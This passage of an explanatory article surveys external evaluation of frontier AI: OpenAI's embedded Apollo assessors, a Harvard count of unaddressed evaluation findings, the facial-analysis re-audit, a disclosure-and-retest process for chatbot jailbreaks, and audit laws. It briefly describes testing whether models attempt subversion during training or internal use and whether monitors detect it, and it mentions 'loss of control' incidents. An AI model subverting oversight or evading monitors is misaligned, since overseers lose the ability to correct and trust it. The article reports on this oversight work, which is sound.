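| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that it would be detectable from their reasoning. One confirmed attempt in the records would refute the third claim. The fourth needs a detection rate, because subversion could be called "detectable" whether a monitor catches half of all attempts or 99%.

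UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

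Critics say this is far from the employee-like access Altman promised. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

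The critics are right about access by the Forum's standard, because assessors who can talk freely only to people on a list don't have the access that senior employees have. The pilots also last weeks or months, whereas Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment. Still, outsiders who can examine a training run's records may find things that nobody could find through an API, and OpenAI has agreed to some useful limits on redaction.

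thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They concentrate on training and internal use, so other testers will still have to find out whether the safeguards work for customers.

### 154 findings without a recorded response

Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues at Harvard looked for evidence that companies act on what outsiders find. Their Belfer Center paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

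| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about leading AI models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

A mitigation counted as a response only if it was a specific step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly connect it to the finding.

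The definition leaves out changes that protect customers but aren't publicly linked to a finding. When OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it described the repair publicly and named CAISI as the finder. If it had made the same repair without saying so, its customers would have been just as safe, but a count of public responses would have missed it. The count would also miss cases where a company announced a new filter without mentioning whose finding had prompted it, or withdrew the vulnerable model for some other reason.

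The 86% may therefore be higher than the share of findings that companies ignored, because some companies may have kept a fix quiet to avoid helping attackers or admitting fault. Some of the other 25 problems may persist, since a documented response isn't necessarily a successful one. Repeating the tests behind all 179 findings on the current products would show which problems remain. This would miss problems in models that are no longer available, but it would not depend on what companies choose to announce.

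There is also little record of governments acting on the findings. The Belfer Center study found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### The face-analysis firms that were tested again

*Actionable Auditing* (2019), a re-audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, found much clearer improvement. The first audit, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' products on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on anyone else. For the re-audit, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same pictures through the three companies' products again in August 2018 and added products from two more companies.

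| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months. In August 2018, Kairos and Amazon, which the first audit hadn't named, were about as bad as those three had been at the start. This is what you would expect if public criticism had pushed the named companies to improve.

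This doesn't prove that naming companies made them improve. Raji and Buolamwini have no earlier results for Kairos and Amazon, which may also have been improving from an even worse start. The named companies also knew how they would be tested and could have concentrated on similar pictures. Testing on a new set of photographs would have shown how far the improvement extended.

IBM's result shows why someone other than the vendor should check a fix. IBM tested its new version on a similar collection of photographs and announced that errors had fallen nearly tenfold. Raji and Buolamwini re-tested it and found that the error rate had only halved. IBM's figure may have been honest, since the two tests used different pictures and perhaps different settings, but a customer who relied on it would have expected far fewer mistakes than the re-test found.

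Wrong guesses about gender from photographs are easier to re-test than most AI safety failures. The right answers don't change, the test pictures stay the same when the software changes, and anyone with an account can submit them again. A company can collect more varied photographs and expect fewer errors, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a chatbot resist every jailbreak. The Belfer Center study measured public responses and the re-audit measured error rates, so their results can both be right.

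### From private notice to a confirmed fix

Security researchers have a well-established sequence for reporting flaws, and Raji and Buolamwini describe a version of it for audits of AI products. For a chatbot, it could work like this:

1. *Private notice.* The finder sends the vendor the version, date, exact requests and answers, with the number of attempts as well as successes. If other vendors' products have the same flaw, they get notice too.
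2. *Deadline.* The two sides agree on a publication date before the vendor starts work. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days. A hosted chatbot may need less time because customers don't have to install anything, while a flaw in a memory chip may have no complete repair.
3. *Fix.* The vendor changes the system and tells the finder what it changed and when. A new filter in the app may leave the API exposed, for example.
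4. *Re-test by the finder.* The finder repeats the original attack, then tries variants designed for the new version, and sends ordinary requests to check for false refusals.
5. *Publication.* The finder publishes on the agreed date whether or not the fix works, if necessary without the details that would help an attacker.

The fourth step requires a realistic number of attempts. If an attack used to work half the time and now fails 20 times in a row, the fix has clearly lowered its success rate. But if the attempts are independent, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

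The vendor also has to give the finder access again for the re-test. UK AISI couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and a vendor may have closed the account an academic used to find the flaw. The two sides should agree on re-test access at the start, and a legal safe harbour would make it less risky for the finder to begin testing.

Published reports should distinguish between "the vendor says it has fixed this" and "the finder could no longer reproduce it on 3 March". If vendors also published follow-up reports, as Charnock and colleagues propose, researchers conducting a later study like the Belfer Center's could tell which findings companies had rejected and which they had fixed without announcing it.

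### What the laws require

Illinois comes closest to requiring regular audits. Its law SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, the same interval New York City sets for hiring tools. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers must also publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. An auditor could check that a company follows its framework without attacking any of its safeguards, so an annual audit needn't include any re-measurement.

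California has started by passing laws on who evaluates AI systems. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which provides for standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Jefferson Public Radio reports that he also asked a group of experts to recommend whether developers should have to host embedded evaluators and what would count as an adequate audit. The group was due to report in November.

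A state can also sue, and a court could eventually order changes that an evaluator has no power to order. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Signatories to the accompanying Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions, such as when they have searched early and still can't find a suitable one. This requirement is tied to models rather than to a yearly schedule. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

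The EU AI Act provides for stronger consequences than arrangements between companies and the evaluators they choose. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand measures to reduce a risk, restrict or recall the model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of keeping that promise.

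Government officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim for an independent board committee to meet by that January date to review their compliance. A company that misses these dates faces bad publicity but no legal penalty under the accord.

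Mandatory audits can also encourage companies to do only the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that evaluators then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. A legislator could reduce this problem by requiring a published re-test after each serious finding, so that the company would still have work to do after paying for its annual audit.
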